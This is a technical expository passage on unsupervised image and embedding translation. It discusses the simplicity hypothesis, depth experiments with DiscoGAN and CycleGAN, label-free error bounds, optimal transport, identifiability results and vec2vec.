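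Practical networks differ from the model in other ways. DiscoGAN first reduces the image through convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position, and then expands it with layers that use the ordinary ReLU. These expanding layers are not invertible, so the inverse lemma doesn't apply. Galanti and colleagues chose depth as their complexity measure partly because it gives a clear ordering and partly because weight norms are hard to compare between architectures. Grillo and Montúfar provide some support for treating depth as a real property of a function. For most ReLU architectures, they found a region of weight settings whose functions no shallower network with generic weights can compute, however wide it is. However, their result concerns exact computation. A mapping with low discrepancy only has to be approximately right, so a shallower network might be enough.

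### Counting reusable parts

Description length handles repetition better than depth does, because a program can define a part once and use it many times. Elmoznino and colleagues use this to define compositional structure. Earlier definitions usually start from a list of parts and a rule for combining them, so they work only when someone already knows the parts. Elmoznino and colleagues instead ask what the best description of the whole contains that the best descriptions of the parts don't.

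They explain the idea with programs. A programmer can divide a program into a library of reusable functions and the remaining code that calls them. The best library is the one that makes the total length shortest. Suppose two program fragments each contain the same 500-bit block, defining a function adds 30 bits, and each call adds 20. For one fragment alone, moving the block into the library increases the length from 500 bits to 550, so the best library leaves it out. For the two fragments together, moving it reduces the length from 1,000 bits to 570, so their best joint library contains a function that neither fragment's own best library has.

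In general, let m_x be the structural part of the best two-part code for x. If x consists of the pieces x_a and x_b, the novel compositional structure of x is

K(m_x | m_a, m_b),

where m_a and m_b are the corresponding descriptions of the pieces. This is the number of bits needed to specify the structure of the whole for someone who already knows the structure of each piece. It is close to zero if the pieces have nothing in common, because the best library for the whole is then just the two libraries side by side. It is also close to zero if the second piece merely uses the library of the first, since nothing new has to be defined. Repeating the comparison on smaller and smaller pieces gives a profile of the scales at which new structure appears.

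Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that such profiles could help explain why depth is useful. Natural data often has structure at several scales, with each level built from the one below, and the layers of a deep network similarly compute new features from earlier ones. On this view, depth is a good inductive bias for data with many levels of reuse and would help less with data that lacks them.

The definition has the usual problems of Kolmogorov complexity and also assumes that each object has a single best description of its structure. Elmoznino and colleagues used computable approximations to search for strings and images with a chosen profile, and found strings with nested patterns and images with visible parts within parts.

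The definition measures how much new structure appears when pieces are combined. Unlike C(f), it does not identify the simpler of two mappings, because a mapping with more new structure is not necessarily simpler or more complex overall. A learner that wants the shortest mapping from bags to shoes would still have to compare total description lengths, which are shorter when parts are reused but are much harder to find than the depth of a network.

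## Testing the hypothesis on image mapping

To test whether the simplest mapping between real collections of images is also the right one, Galanti and colleagues checked their three predictions on DiscoGAN, using images of 64 by 64 pixels. DiscoGAN's encoder, which shrinks the image, and its decoder, which expands it again, have equal numbers of layers, so depth changes in steps of two. They left CycleGAN for later because its discriminator evaluates small patches of an image, and this local constraint could hide the extra freedom that more layers give.

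Most of the tests used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled for attributes such as sex and hair colour. The learner had to turn men into women, blond hair into black, or faces with glasses into faces without, and to do the reverse of each. No photographs of the correct answers exist for these tasks, so the results are harder to interpret than those of an ordinary test.

### Training without circularity

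The first prediction was that a small enough network does not need circularity. Earlier work gave little reason to expect this. When Kim and colleagues trained DiscoGAN's network without circularity, it mapped images of cars seen from many angles to images of cars seen from only a few. Even a three-layer network that took five clusters of points in the plane to ten others mapped several clusters to the same place.

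Galanti and colleagues found that adversarial training alone worked for all three face attributes, with outputs that clearly resembled the inputs. It also worked between photographs of shoes and drawings of their edges. It failed to produce a meaningful mapping between bags and shoes, the example that motivated the hypothesis. They used DiscoGAN's published depth for each dataset, so a shallower network might have done better on the bags. But if any failure can be attributed to the network being too large, the prediction is hard to refute.

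Those judgements were made by eye. *Risk Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with IPMs* (Galanti, Benaim and Wolf, 2021) reports a better test, which uses CycleGAN on two datasets that contain the correct answers. One pairs aerial photographs with maps, and the other pairs photographs of building façades with labelled diagrams. The learner never sees which images are paired. The test compares each output with the correct answer using a descriptor, a list of numbers that an image-recognition network computes from a picture. The similarity of two descriptors is at most 1. The table gives averages over 20 trials.

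| Training | Maps | Façades |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial and circularity terms | 0.601 | 0.319 |
| Adversarial terms only | 0.585 | 0.363 |
| Circularity terms only | 0.391 | 0.275 |
| No mapping (input returned unchanged) | 0.358 | 0.242 |

Removing circularity made little difference, while removing the adversarial terms eliminated most of the benefit of training. These results support the claim that circularity is often unnecessary. They don't show that a small network is the reason, because CycleGAN's patch-based discriminator may also have kept the outputs close to the inputs.

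### How depth changes the results

Galanti and colleagues tested the second prediction, that depth needs careful tuning, by adding layers to DiscoGAN and removing them. They measured discrepancy and the similarity between each face's descriptors before and after mapping, this time using descriptors from a network trained to recognise faces. A good mapping should change the sex or hair colour but keep the person recognisable. The table gives the results for two of the six tasks.

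| Layers | Men to women: discrepancy | Men to women: similarity | Blond to black: discrepancy | Blond to black: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.527 | 0.301 | 0.467 | 0.365 |
| 6 | 0.203 | 0.269 | 0.214 | 0.287 |
| 8 | 0.091 | 0.103 | 0.092 | 0.240 |
| 10 | 0.094 | 0.106 | 0.097 | 0.106 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.089 | 0.094 | 0.091 |
| 14 | 0.086 | 0.100 | 0.081 | 0.087 |

Galanti and colleagues conclude that networks with 6 or 8 layers work best. Correspondence is better at 6 layers, and discrepancy is lower at 8. Shallower networks fail to produce the target class, while deeper ones produce convincing faces of a different person. The drop in similarity is large, and something like it appears in all six tasks.

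Similarity alone can't identify the best depth. In every task it is highest at 4 layers, where the mapping often fails to make the required change, and returning the photograph unchanged would give a perfect score of 1. Galanti and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the two classes apart, but for men to women its accuracy was 0.938 at 4 layers and between 0.932 and 0.940 at all other depths, so accuracy barely reflects the failure that is visible in the discrepancy. The case for 6 or 8 layers therefore depends on weighing similarity against discrepancy and on looking at the pictures.

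The 8-layer result for men to women is also uncertain. A second table in the same paper gives that network a similarity of 0.280 instead of 0.103, and a discrepancy of 0.077 instead of 0.091. For women to men, the similarity is 0.260 in one table and 0.110 in the other. The paper does not explain these differences. If the higher figures are right, similarity persists up to 8 layers and drops sharply at 10, as it does for hair colour. If both sets are right, two training runs of one architecture can differ about as much as networks of very different depths. The 2021 paper also gives 0.103 for men to women, but its first four similarities for that task are identical to the earlier ones, so this may not be a new measurement.

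Lost visual detail could also explain the drop. *Improving Shape Deformation in Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) points out that the narrow middle of DiscoGAN's network can lose visual details of the input. If each encoder layer halves the image's height and width, as is common in such networks, an 8-layer network reduces the image to a 4 by 4 grid and a 10-layer network reduces it to 2 by 2. Adding layers would then give the network more possible mappings but also preserve less of the original face. A deep network might therefore produce a stranger's face either because it has learned a rearranged mapping or because it has lost the information needed to draw the right face.

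A shortage of training images is a less likely cause. According to *Theoretical Insights into CycleGAN* (2024), deeper networks can approximate the required functions better, but their performance is harder to estimate from a limited sample. This could favour a middling depth even without any ambiguity. But in 2021 Galanti and colleagues found that discrepancy on test images stayed low in the deepest networks, which suggests that these networks had learned the target distribution well enough.

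In their 2021 experiments, Galanti and colleagues searched at each depth over learning rates, layer widths and the weight given to circularity. The best similarities still fell as depth increased, with or without circularity, so poor settings for the deeper networks probably don't explain the drop. They also varied the depth of CycleGAN's network for turning aerial photographs into maps. It did best with 4 or 6 layers, and with more layers the maps no longer corresponded to the photographs, though they judged this by eye.

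Weight norms showed no such pattern. For mappings from men to women, the sum of the absolute weights rose from 6,382 at 4 layers to 71,930 at 12, as one would expect with more weights. To compare the mappings at equal size, Galanti and colleagues trained an 18-layer network to imitate each of them. The imitation of the 12-layer mapping had the smallest norm for men to women, and the imitation of the 10-layer mapping had the smallest for women to men. None of the norms they measured was smallest at 6 or 8 layers. This is only weak evidence against the weight norm as a complexity measure, because one trained imitation may have a much larger norm than is necessary to compute the function.

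### Searching for rearrangements

The counting theorem is useful only if the third prediction holds and simple density-preserving mappings are rare. Galanti and colleagues trained DiscoGAN to map a dataset to itself and added a term that rewarded it for moving each output away from its input. They did this for male faces, female faces, bags, shoes, and the edges of bags and shoes. If the network could rearrange a dataset without changing its distribution, the added term should have led it to do so.

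Galanti and colleagues report finding no density-preserving mapping apart from the identity. The shallowest networks learned to return the image almost unchanged despite the reward. Somewhat deeper ones changed the background colour. The deepest learned other mappings, which they discounted because mapping an image there and back did not return the original.

However, the paper's definition of a density-preserving mapping requires only low discrepancy, not accurate round trips, and some of the discounted networks seem to meet it. For male faces, the 14-layer network had a discrepancy of 0.10 and a distance of 0.45 from its inputs, compared with a distance of 0.09 for the 4-layer network, which left images nearly unchanged. For female faces, an 8-layer network had a discrepancy of 0.15 and a distance of 0.43. In the depth experiments, 6-layer networks with a discrepancy of about 0.2 counted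 as acceptable. With minimal mappings of 6 layers, an 8-layer rearrangement is well within the range that the counting theorem covers.

Requiring circularity is reasonable because the theorem concerns a model in which every function is invertible, which excludes mappings that lose the original image. But a failed round trip shows only that training did not find a good return mapping, which is not evidence that none exists. The discrepancy measurements are also rather unreliable. The identity has zero discrepancy by definition, yet the 4-layer network for male faces, which stayed closest to the identity, scored 0.37.

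Later experiments did find rearrangements. Moriakov and colleagues, for example, obtained swapped digits from CycleGAN without any reward for moving away from the identity. Shrestha and colleagues show that several more recent methods turned a 7 into a different digit when matching handwritten digits with rotated ones. Simple rearrangements therefore seem common enough to cause trouble in some image domains, however common or rare they are among photographs of faces.

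### Using a small network as a guide

If small networks find the right correspondence but draw poor pictures, and large networks do the opposite, a small network could guide a large one. Galanti and colleagues turned this idea into a two-step algorithm:

1. Find the smallest depth k1 at which a network can reach a fairly low discrepancy, and train a network g of that depth.
2. Train a network h of greater depth k2 to minimise disc(h ∘ D_A, D_B) + λ · R_A[h, g].

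The second term penalises h for differing from g, with strength λ. In the experiments, g had 6 layers and was trained with the full DiscoGAN objective, including circularity. The larger network, h, was trained in one direction only, because g already supplied the correspondence. An early version of the 2021 paper calls this "inverted knowledge distillation", since distillation usually means training a small network to imitate a large one.

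| Network | Men to women: similarity | Men to women: discrepancy | Black to blond: similarity | Black to blond: discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers (g) | 0.267 | 0.230 | 0.270 | 0.264 |
| 8 layers, no guide | 0.280 | 0.077 | 0.240 | 0.073 |
| 8 layers, guided | 0.316 | 0.087 | 0.287 | 0.077 |
| 10 layers, no guide | 0.106 | 0.094 | 0.106 | 0.094 |
| 10 layers, guided | 0.204 | 0.109 | 0.179 | 0.165 |
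| 12 layers, no guide | 0.089 | 0.083 | 0.087 | 0.084 |
| 12 layers, guided | 0.197 | 0.127 | 0.180 | 0.168 |

The guided 8-layer networks improved on g in both respects and also produced better images. In one example, g left traces of a beard when it turned a man into a woman, and the larger network removed them. In another, g recoloured a red object behind a woman's head along with her blond hair, while an 8-layer network recoloured the hair but not the object.

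At 8 layers, the gain over an unguided network of the same depth is modest. For men to women, similarity rises from 0.280 to 0.316 and discrepancy gets slightly worse. The gain in similarity would be far larger if the other table's figure of 0.103 for the unguided network were correct.

The deeper networks are more informative about the hypothesis. Using a guide nearly doubled similarity at 10 layers, so a 10-layer network can preserve more of a face than it does after ordinary training. The network's narrow middle therefore can't explain the whole drop in similarity, though it may explain part of it, because no guided network with 10 or 12 layers matched the guided one with 8. Galanti and colleagues suggest that better optimisation might close this gap. The penalty also pulls h towards the outputs of a network that changes faces less, which would raise similarity by itself. If g has the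 wrong correspondence, as with the mirror-image cars, h will learn it too.

### An error bound without labels

Bounds such as the Occam bound use the training error, which a learner can't compute without paired examples. The learner can still measure how far apart two of its own mappings are, because that requires only inputs from domain A.

Write y for the target mapping, and let P be the set of candidates, meaning the mappings that a training method might return and that fit domain B about equally well. Suppose training has returned h1, and let h be any other candidate. Benaim and colleagues start from the triangle inequality. The distance from h1 to y is at most the distance from h1 to h plus the distance from h to y. For squared distances, the version in the 2021 paper is

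R_A[h1, y] ≤ 3 R_A[h1, h] + 3 R_A[h, y].

We don't know which candidate is closest to the target, but it can be no further from h1 than the candidate furthest from h1. The first term is therefore at most three times the largest value of R_A[h1, h2] over all h2 in P. If the candidates all agree with one another and one of them is close to the target, they are all close to it.

In 2017, Benaim and colleagues simply assumed that some candidate is close to the target, which is their Occam's razor property. Galanti and colleagues replaced this assumption in 2021 with an argument about discriminators. Here a discriminator d gives each image a number, and the mismatch ρ between the mapped samples and domain B is the largest difference in average score that any allowed discriminator can produce. Because y(x) has exactly the distribution D_B,

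ρ ≥ E[d(h(x)) − d(y(x))]

for every allowed d. Now suppose that at each correct output y(x), the gradient of d, its direction and rate of steepest increase, equals h(x) − y(x). Moving from y(x) to h(x) then changes the score by the squared distance between them, apart from a correction for the curvature of d. If the curvature is at most 1, the correction is at most half of that squared distance. So ρ is at least half of R_A[h, y], which means that R_A[h, y] ≤ 2ρ.

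No allowed discriminator is likely to have exactly the right gradient everywhere. Let K be the average length of the difference between the gradient of d at y(x) and h(x) − y(x), and let L be the largest distance between h(x) and y(x). The inequality becomes R_A[h, y] ≤ 2ρ + 2LK, and substituting it into the first one gives

R_A[h1, y] ≤ 3 · (largest R_A[h1, h2]) + 6ρ + 6LK.

The three terms measure how much the candidates disagree, the mismatch with domain B, and how far the discriminators fail to point from the correct outputs to the candidate's outputs. The full theorem adds terms for the error in estimating averages from finite samples, and these terms normally shrink as the samples grow.

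The bound gives a reason to prefer the shallowest network that fits well. Extra layers can reduce ρ but also tend to admit more candidates, and the furthest of these may be further away. Unlike the Occam bound, this one has no term for the length of the chosen mapping, so a simple class of networks helps only because its members can differ less from one another.

### What the bound has to assume

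A learner can estimate the first two terms, but K depends on the correct outputs, so using the bound without labels requires assuming that K is small. Galanti and colleagues present this as an advance on the 2017 assumption, because a richer class of discriminators can reduce K without making the mapping networks deeper. The advance seems limited, since the inequality R_A[h, y] ≤ 2ρ + 2LK implies that any candidate with small ρ and K is close to the target. Assuming a small K for a candidate that fits well therefore still means assuming that some candidate approximates the target.

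In the example of the two line segments, the second coordinate is constant within each domain, so we can ignore it and treat the target as mapping x to x. Suppose training can only return 1 − x. The first two terms of the bound are then zero, because the fit is perfect and there is no other candidate to disagree with. But the true average squared error is 1/3. The ideal discriminator would have gradient 1 − 2x at x, which requires a curvature of 2. With curvature limited to 1, the best available gradient is 1/2 − x, which leaves K = 1/4. With L = 1, the bound is 6 × 1/4 = 1.5. This is above the true error only because the bound includes the K term, which a learner without pairs would have dropped.

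If both x and 1 − x are candidates, each is the furthest solution from the other, at an average squared distance of 1/3. The learner would discover that the problem is ambiguous, but it would estimate the same error for the right mapping, whose true error is zero, as for the wrong one.

Galanti and colleagues measured K in three experiments, using correct pairs that a learner would not normally have. K was well below the average distance between the mapping's outputs and the correct ones, and it fell as they widened the discriminator. Some reduction was inevitable, because a constant discriminator has zero gradient and makes K equal to that distance. The experiments support the assumption for those datasets, but someone with a new pair of domains and no matched examples can't repeat the check.

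### Predicting success in practice

To estimate the first term, Galanti and colleagues train a second network h2 to minimise

ρ(h2 ∘ D_A, D_B) − λ · R_A[h1, h2].

The function h2 has to fit domain B while disagreeing with h1 as much as possible. The experiment keeps only versions of h2 whose mismatch with domain B is at most twice the lowest reached with that architecture. Training might miss the version that disagrees most with h1, so the result is an estimate that could be lower than the true maximum.

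They tested the estimate on five datasets for which correct pairs exist: shoes and bags with drawings of their edges, street scenes and façades with labels, and aerial photographs with maps. They used DiscoGAN, CycleGAN and DistanceGAN, which replaces circularity with the requirement that inputs that are far apart have outputs that are far apart. The table gives the range of correlations between the estimate and the true error across the datasets. The last two rows come from Benaim and colleagues, who did not test CycleGAN.

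| What varied | DiscoGAN | DistanceGAN | CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 0.85 to 1.00 | 0.48 to 1.00 | 0.73 to 0.99 |
| Number of layers | 0.94 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 0.98 | not tested |
| Individual image | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.51 to 0.98 | not tested |

The first row concerns when to stop training. A user would keep the version of h1 with the lowest estimate, once the networks fit well enough for the estimate to be meaningful, which takes a few passes through the data. In 14 of the 15 combinations of method and dataset, the estimate correlated more strongly with the true error than any of the training losses did. The exception was DiscoGAN on façades, where a circularity loss had a correlation of 0.92 and the estimate 0.85. The adversarial losses correlated poorly with the true error, and often fell while it rose.

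These correlations look somewhat stronger than they are, because successive points in one training run are not independent, and two quantities that both fall during training will correlate even if they are otherwise barely related. The results for depth avoid this problem because each point is a separately trained network, but each dataset has only a few points. These results are also the most relevant to the simplicity hypothesis, since they show that disagreement among solutions predicts which depth gives the lowest true error.

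Galanti and colleagues also used the estimate to choose several settings at once with Hyperband, a search method that normally needs labelled examples. Varying the depth, batch size and learning rate together gave clearly lower true errors than varying depth alone. The search mostly chose 3 layers. This figure apparently counts the encoder and decoder separately, so the total would be 6, which matches the best depth for faces.

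To assess individual images, Benaim and colleagues trained a new h2 for each one, pushing it to differ from h1 on that image. This takes a lot of computation, but it can identify a doubtful output even when the mapping is good on average.

In all five datasets, each image has essentially one correct answer in one direction, such as from a shoe to its edges, and the tests measured error in that direction. In the other direction, many colours of shoe suit the same drawing. The furthest solution may then be another correct answer, which would make the estimate too high. Galanti and colleagues address this by making h1 and h2 share an encoder and differ only in their decoders, so that the shared encoder can determine choices such as colour. Lower estimates then corresponded to more realistic shoes and bags that matched the drawings better, though the researchers again had to judge this by eye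 because there was no single correct answer to compare against.

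## Other explanations of how the right mapping is found

The small networks that kept faces recognisable in Galanti and colleagues' experiments also changed each photograph very little. A preference for small changes would therefore explain those results about as well as a preference for simple mappings. Other researchers attribute successful mappings to extra information about the samples, or to structure that the two domains share.

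### What an explanation has to select

CycleGAN's objective has as many perfect solutions as there are rearrangements of domain A, because exactly one rearrangement connects any two perfect solutions. If a network could separate a handwritten digit's class from its style, and the ten classes were equally common, permuting the classes alone would give 10! = 3,628,800 solutions. Some rearrangements are also smooth enough for a network to learn. If a smooth invertible function f generates the images from Gaussian noise, then f ∘ T ∘ f^(−1) is a smooth rearrangement of the images for every rotation T of the noise.

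One remedy is to add an identity loss, which penalises a mapping for changing its input. Moriakov and colleagues tried this when translating one type of brain MRI scan into another. Mirroring a scan left to right should barely affect the distribution. Without the identity loss, mirroring the outputs raised the objective only from 0.83 to 1.01, although it reduced accuracy by more than 8 decibels. With an identity loss of weight 10, mirroring raised the objective from 0.46 to 2.31. But the identity loss raised the accuracy of the unmirrored outputs only from 23.8 to 24.6 decibels, because the network had already kept the right orientation without it, even though the objective favoured that orientation only slightly.

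Moriakov and colleagues suspect that the architecture strongly influences which mapping a network finds. Their network for brain scans had skip connections, which pass early results directly to later layers and make it easy to reproduce the input. Their network for digits, which swapped 2s and 6s, had no such connections between its encoder and decoder. The two experiments differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

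### Moving samples as little as possible

In *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation*, de Bézenac, Ayed and Gallinari (2019) explain CycleGAN's success by a bias towards small changes. They find the simplicity hypothesis interesting, but object that a complexity measure based on layers doesn't account for what the samples mean.

CycleGAN's mapping network contains residual blocks, each of which computes x + v(x), where v is a small network. If the initial weights are small, v(x) is close to zero and the whole stack starts near the identity. Training then tends to move samples only about as far as needed to fit domain B. To test this, de Bézenac and colleagues varied the scale of the initial weights on a toy problem with known pairs. CycleGAN recovered the pairs at a scale of 0.01, but at a scale of 1 it failed to recover them and moved the samples much further. A method that explicitly penalised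 movement recovered the pairs even from large initial weights.

The number of layers was the same throughout, so depth can't explain the difference. A complexity measure based on the weight norm might explain it, since large initial weights tend to lead to large final weights.

The preference also has an exact form. Among all mappings h for which h ∘ D_A = D_B, choose the one that minimises

E[c(x, h(x))],

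where c(x, y) is the cost of moving x to y. This is the problem of optimal transport. If both distributions have densities and c is a strictly convex function of x − y, such as the squared distance, there is exactly one solution, and it is invertible. Circularity then follows without a separate term in the objective. The rule also settles the example of the two line segments, where minimal complexity could not choose between x and 1 − x. Keeping x moves every point by 1.5, while reversing the segment moves every point except the midpoint further.

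However, the mapping that moves points least can differ from the least complex one. Suppose half the points of A are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the other half between 0 and 2. B is the mirror image of A, with half its points between −2 and 0 and half between 0 and 1. Exactly two continuous invertible functions map A to B. The table shows how many layers each function takes in the one-unit networks whose Leaky ReLU halves negative numbers.

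| Mapping | Layers needed | Average squared distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| −x | 0 | 10/3 |
| 2x for negative x, x/2 for positive x | 2 | 1/3 |

Suppose each number measures how much brighter or darker than mid-grey a pixel is. If B contains photographic negatives, the target is −x, so the least-moving mapping is wrong. The least complex mapping is wrong if B instead contains the same prints with darker shadows and dimmer highlights, because the target is then the two-layer function.

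De Bézenac and colleagues separated the two preferences in a similar way with an experiment on images. In one domain, zeros appeared on the left of the image and ones on the right. In the other, the positions were reversed. A mapping could fit perfectly either by changing each zero to a one and each one to a zero in place, or by moving each digit to the other side. CycleGAN changed the digit in place 99.9 per cent of the time and never moved it.

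Counting layers would favour moving the digit over redrawing it in place. Swapping the left and right halves of an image only reorders its pixels, which is a linear operation and adds no layers in Galanti and colleagues' model, whereas redrawing a zero as a one is presumably nonlinear. Redrawing the digit in place alters fewer pixels, so the result supports the least-movement account. A defender of simplicity could still reply that moving a digit across the image is difficult for a convolutional network, because each layer combines only nearby pixels, and that complexity should be measured relative to that architecture.

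To make their own method move the digits instead, de Bézenac and colleagues computed the cost from a pretrained encoder's features, leaving out those that a classifier used to predict position. The method then moved the digit correctly in 83.4 per cent of cases. This required position labels, and the designers decided which changes added no cost. Designers are as free to choose the cost function as they are to choose the language used to measure description length.

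Later methods continue this approach. *CyclOT* (2026) learns the mappings in both directions that move the data least, measured by squared distance, with tests on faces, single cells and chest X-rays. Another test maps the digits 0 to 4 onto 5 to 9, where no mapping is obviously the intended one and squared distance alone determines which digit becomes which. *Multi-domain image generation and translation with identifiability guarantees* also enforces a kind of minimal change between domains, based on the theory of separating mixed signals into independent components.

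### Matching labelled groups

Extra information can remove the ambiguity without any preference among mappings. *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) uses samples that are all labelled for some trait that the target mapping preserves, such as hair colour. The learner still doesn't know which samples belong together, but it must match the distributions for each label separately, using one discriminator per label.

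Suppose half of all bags and half of all shoes are striped, but 70 per cent of leather bags and leather shoes are. A mapping that swaps stripes and checks would still produce the right proportion of striped shoes overall, but only 30 per cent of the leather shoes would be striped, and the discriminator for leather could detect this.

Shrestha and Fu call the labelled groups sufficiently diverse if, for any two non-overlapping connected open regions of the domain, at least one label gives the two regions different probabilities. Under this condition, the identity is the only continuous invertible map φ that preserves the distribution for every label. If φ moved some point, a small enough region R around that point would not overlap its image φ(R). Because φ preserves the distributions, R and φ(R) would have equal probability under every label, which contradicts the condition.

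Their main theorem supposes that any two groups fail the condition with probability at most ρ. With I groups, the learner then identifies the target with probability at least

1 − ρ^(I(I − 1)/2).

For four groups and ρ = 1/2, the formula gives 98.4 per cent. It multiplies the failure probabilities of all six pairs of groups, which is justified if the pairs fail independently, but pairs that share a group may not.

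The condition is also harder to meet in the plane than on a line. On a line, no rearrangement preserves two Gaussians of equal width but different means, because each is symmetric about a different point. In the plane, reflection across the line through their centres preserves both. Every pair of round Gaussians in the plane therefore fails the condition, so ρ is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. A third Gaussian centred off that line rules out the reflection, but the theorem still gives no guarantee because its condition applies to groups two at a time.

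A second theorem allows for partial failure. If the regions that the labels fail to distinguish are at most r across, and the target stretches distances by a factor of at most L, the error at any sample is at most 2rL.

Shrestha and Fu rotated the images of one domain by 90 degrees to make the correspondence harder to find. They scored outputs by LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, for which lower is better. When they mapped handwritten digits to rotated ones using digit labels, their method scored 0.11, while six competing versions of earlier methods scored between 0.25 and 0.34. This result is unsurprising, because the labels were exactly what the mapping had to preserve. Mapping drawings to rotated shoes is a better test, because the labels gave only four types of footwear. On this task their method scored 0.29 and the others between 0.38 and 0.65. The competitor that scored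 0.38 used the same labels, so part of the gain came from how Shrestha and Fu's method used them.

Adversarial training is often unstable, and it gives only the endpoint of each sample's translation. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (Shrestha and Fu, 2025) therefore replaces it with a method based on differential equations, which also produces the path from source to target. Such paths are useful for studying how cells develop and for planning robot routes.

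Labelling every sample can take a lot of work. In theory, Shrestha and colleagues need only one matched pair, because they also favor a kind of simplicity. Their method looks for the mapping whose Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input, has the fewest nonzero entries. Under their assumptions, the remaining candidates differ from the target only by reordering the D input coordinates and reversing some of them. There are at most 2^D · D! such candidates, and a randomly drawn matched pair rules out every wrong one with probability 1.

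In a two-dimensional test, where at most eight candidates remain, the average error was 0.83 without the pair and 0.17 with it. For drawings and rotated shoes, Shrestha and colleagues used ten pairs, because real images meet the assumptions only roughly and training doesn't find the exact optimum. Their LPIPS score was 0.32, close to the 0.29 achieved with labels for every image. They also matched measurements of gene activity and DNA accessibility in lung cancer cells. There, too, a single pair made a meaningful difference only in combination with the preference for a sparse Jacobian, which reduces an infinite set of mappings to a finite list from which the pair can select one.

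### Why richer languages may be easier to translate

There are no labels or matched pairs for sperm whale communication. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues (2022) ask when a learner could translate it anyway. Their learner has samples of source texts and a prior, which gives each English text a probability of being a translation. A language model could supply the prior. The learner then chooses, from a finite class of N translators, the one whose translations of the samples are most probable overall.

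This requirement is weaker than low discrepancy because translations would only have to be plausible. Correct translations would not have the same distribution as ordinary English, since whales don't talk about smartphones.

In the "common nonsense" model, a source language has T possible texts, and a random fraction α of all texts is nonsense in both languages. A translator that is wrong about a fraction ε of the source texts makes εT mistakes. Each mistake avoids the nonsense with probability 1 − α, so all of them avoid it with probability of about e^(−αεT). The union bound over N translators, with δ as the accepted probability of failure, then gives roughly

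ε ≤ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (αT).

If the learner has only m samples, the smaller of m and T replaces T. Up to constants, the result is the Occam bound divided by α, even though the learner has seen no correct translations.

The actual theorem has larger constants. Suppose specifying a translator takes a million bits, a tenth of texts are nonsense, and the source language has 100 billion texts. After somewhat more than six billion samples, the theorem limits the error to 0.7 per cent, with a 1 per cent chance of failure. For a language with only a billion texts, the limit is 67 per cent however many samples the learner has. A richer language is easier to translate because there are more texts that a wrong translator could turn into nonsense. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, so for some classes of translators no method can do much better.

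Their other model gives language more structure. Each text states a relation between two things, such as which animal eats which, and the translator has to match r source words with some of n target words. If α now measures how far the two languages agree about these relations, and d is the average number of relations per word, the error is at most on the order of

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m).

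More samples shrink only the second term. The first term shrinks as each word takes part in more relations. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with Welsh sentences about animals. One Welsh sentence and one English sentence each repeat an animal's name, which suggests that "siarc" means "shark", and the meanings of the remaining words can be worked out from their relations to it. In simulations with ten target words, translation became more accurate as the source language gained words.

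Neither model describes a real language, and both generate their structure at random. Random structures seldom have symmetries, which is why wrong translators can be detected. Human languages may have more of them. For example, a translator that swapped "left" and "right" everywhere would produce few sentences that anyone could recognise as nonsense. Goldwasser and colleagues raise a related worry, that two beings might converse through an erroneous translator and both find the conversation natural. Their bounds also don't provide a way to find the best translator in a reasonable time.

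### Translating between embedding spaces

Text embeddings allow a test on real data with known answers, because anyone can run the same text through two models and compare the results. Within one model, passages with similar meanings get similar lists of numbers, but one model usually can't use another's lists. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that sufficiently large vision models converge on the same underlying representation. Jha, Zhang and colleagues propose a stronger version for text in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They conjecture that models trained with the same objective on different data become similar enough for a learner to translate between them without seeing the same text embedded by both.

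The vec2vec system maps embeddings from both models into a shared space, and from there into either model's space. Training combines adversarial losses and circularity with a term that keeps the similarity of any two embeddings about the same after translation. The two models embedded different sets of a million passages each, so the learner never saw the same passage embedded by both.

Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec by translating an embedding and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings came from the same passage. They tried 20 combinations of source and target among five models. In six of these, both models were built on an earlier model, BERT, and the untranslated embedding already found the right passage at least 99 per cent of the time, so these pairs provide little evidence about translation. In the other 14, the untranslated embedding did no better than chance, while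 vec2vec found the right passage between 82 and 100 per cent of the time.

The least-movement account has difficulty explaining those 14 cases. The cosine similarity between a passage's two embeddings, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between −0.03 and 0.04. The correct mapping therefore moves an embedding about as far as moving it to a random one would. Jha and colleagues also tried several optimal transport methods, which had the advantage of access to all the candidate answers. The best of these ranked the right passage no higher than 2,664th on average.

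The translations worked less well on specialised text. After training on search queries and answers from Wikipedia, the mapping from a model called GTR to one called E5 found the right passage 84 per cent of the time on similar text, but only 1 per cent of the time on medical records. The average cosine similarity to the correct embedding fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. The embeddings of medical records are probably so close together that a small error is enough to mistake one record for another. A high cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that a translation has kept what distinguishes one text from another. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues selected the best of several starting points.

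The follow-up *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations for the same task. If these are enough, the mapping between two embedding spaces counts as zero layers in Galanti and colleagues' model, although the matrix for a full linear transformation between two 768-dimensional spaces has about 590,000 entries.

### Shared structure or simple mappings

Two domains share structure in a useful sense only if a mapping of some restricted kind matches them, so the structure shared by vec2vec's two spaces does not explain its success independently of simplicity. De Bézenac and colleagues show that any two distributions with densities have infinitely many perfect invertible mappings between them. Each mapping turns the first distribution into a Gaussian, rotates it by some angle, and turns the result into the second. If any invertible mapping counted as shared structure, photographs of handbags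 would have the same structure as any other continuous domain of the same dimension.

Simplicity alone isn't enough to identify the right mapping, because every rotation of a round Gaussian maps it onto itself, and all these rotations are equally simple. Real embeddings form an irregular cloud, which few rotations or reflections map onto itself. The similarity term in vec2vec pushes the learner towards mappings that are roughly rotations or reflections. Finding the right mapping seems to require both the mapping's simplicity and the cloud's irregularity.

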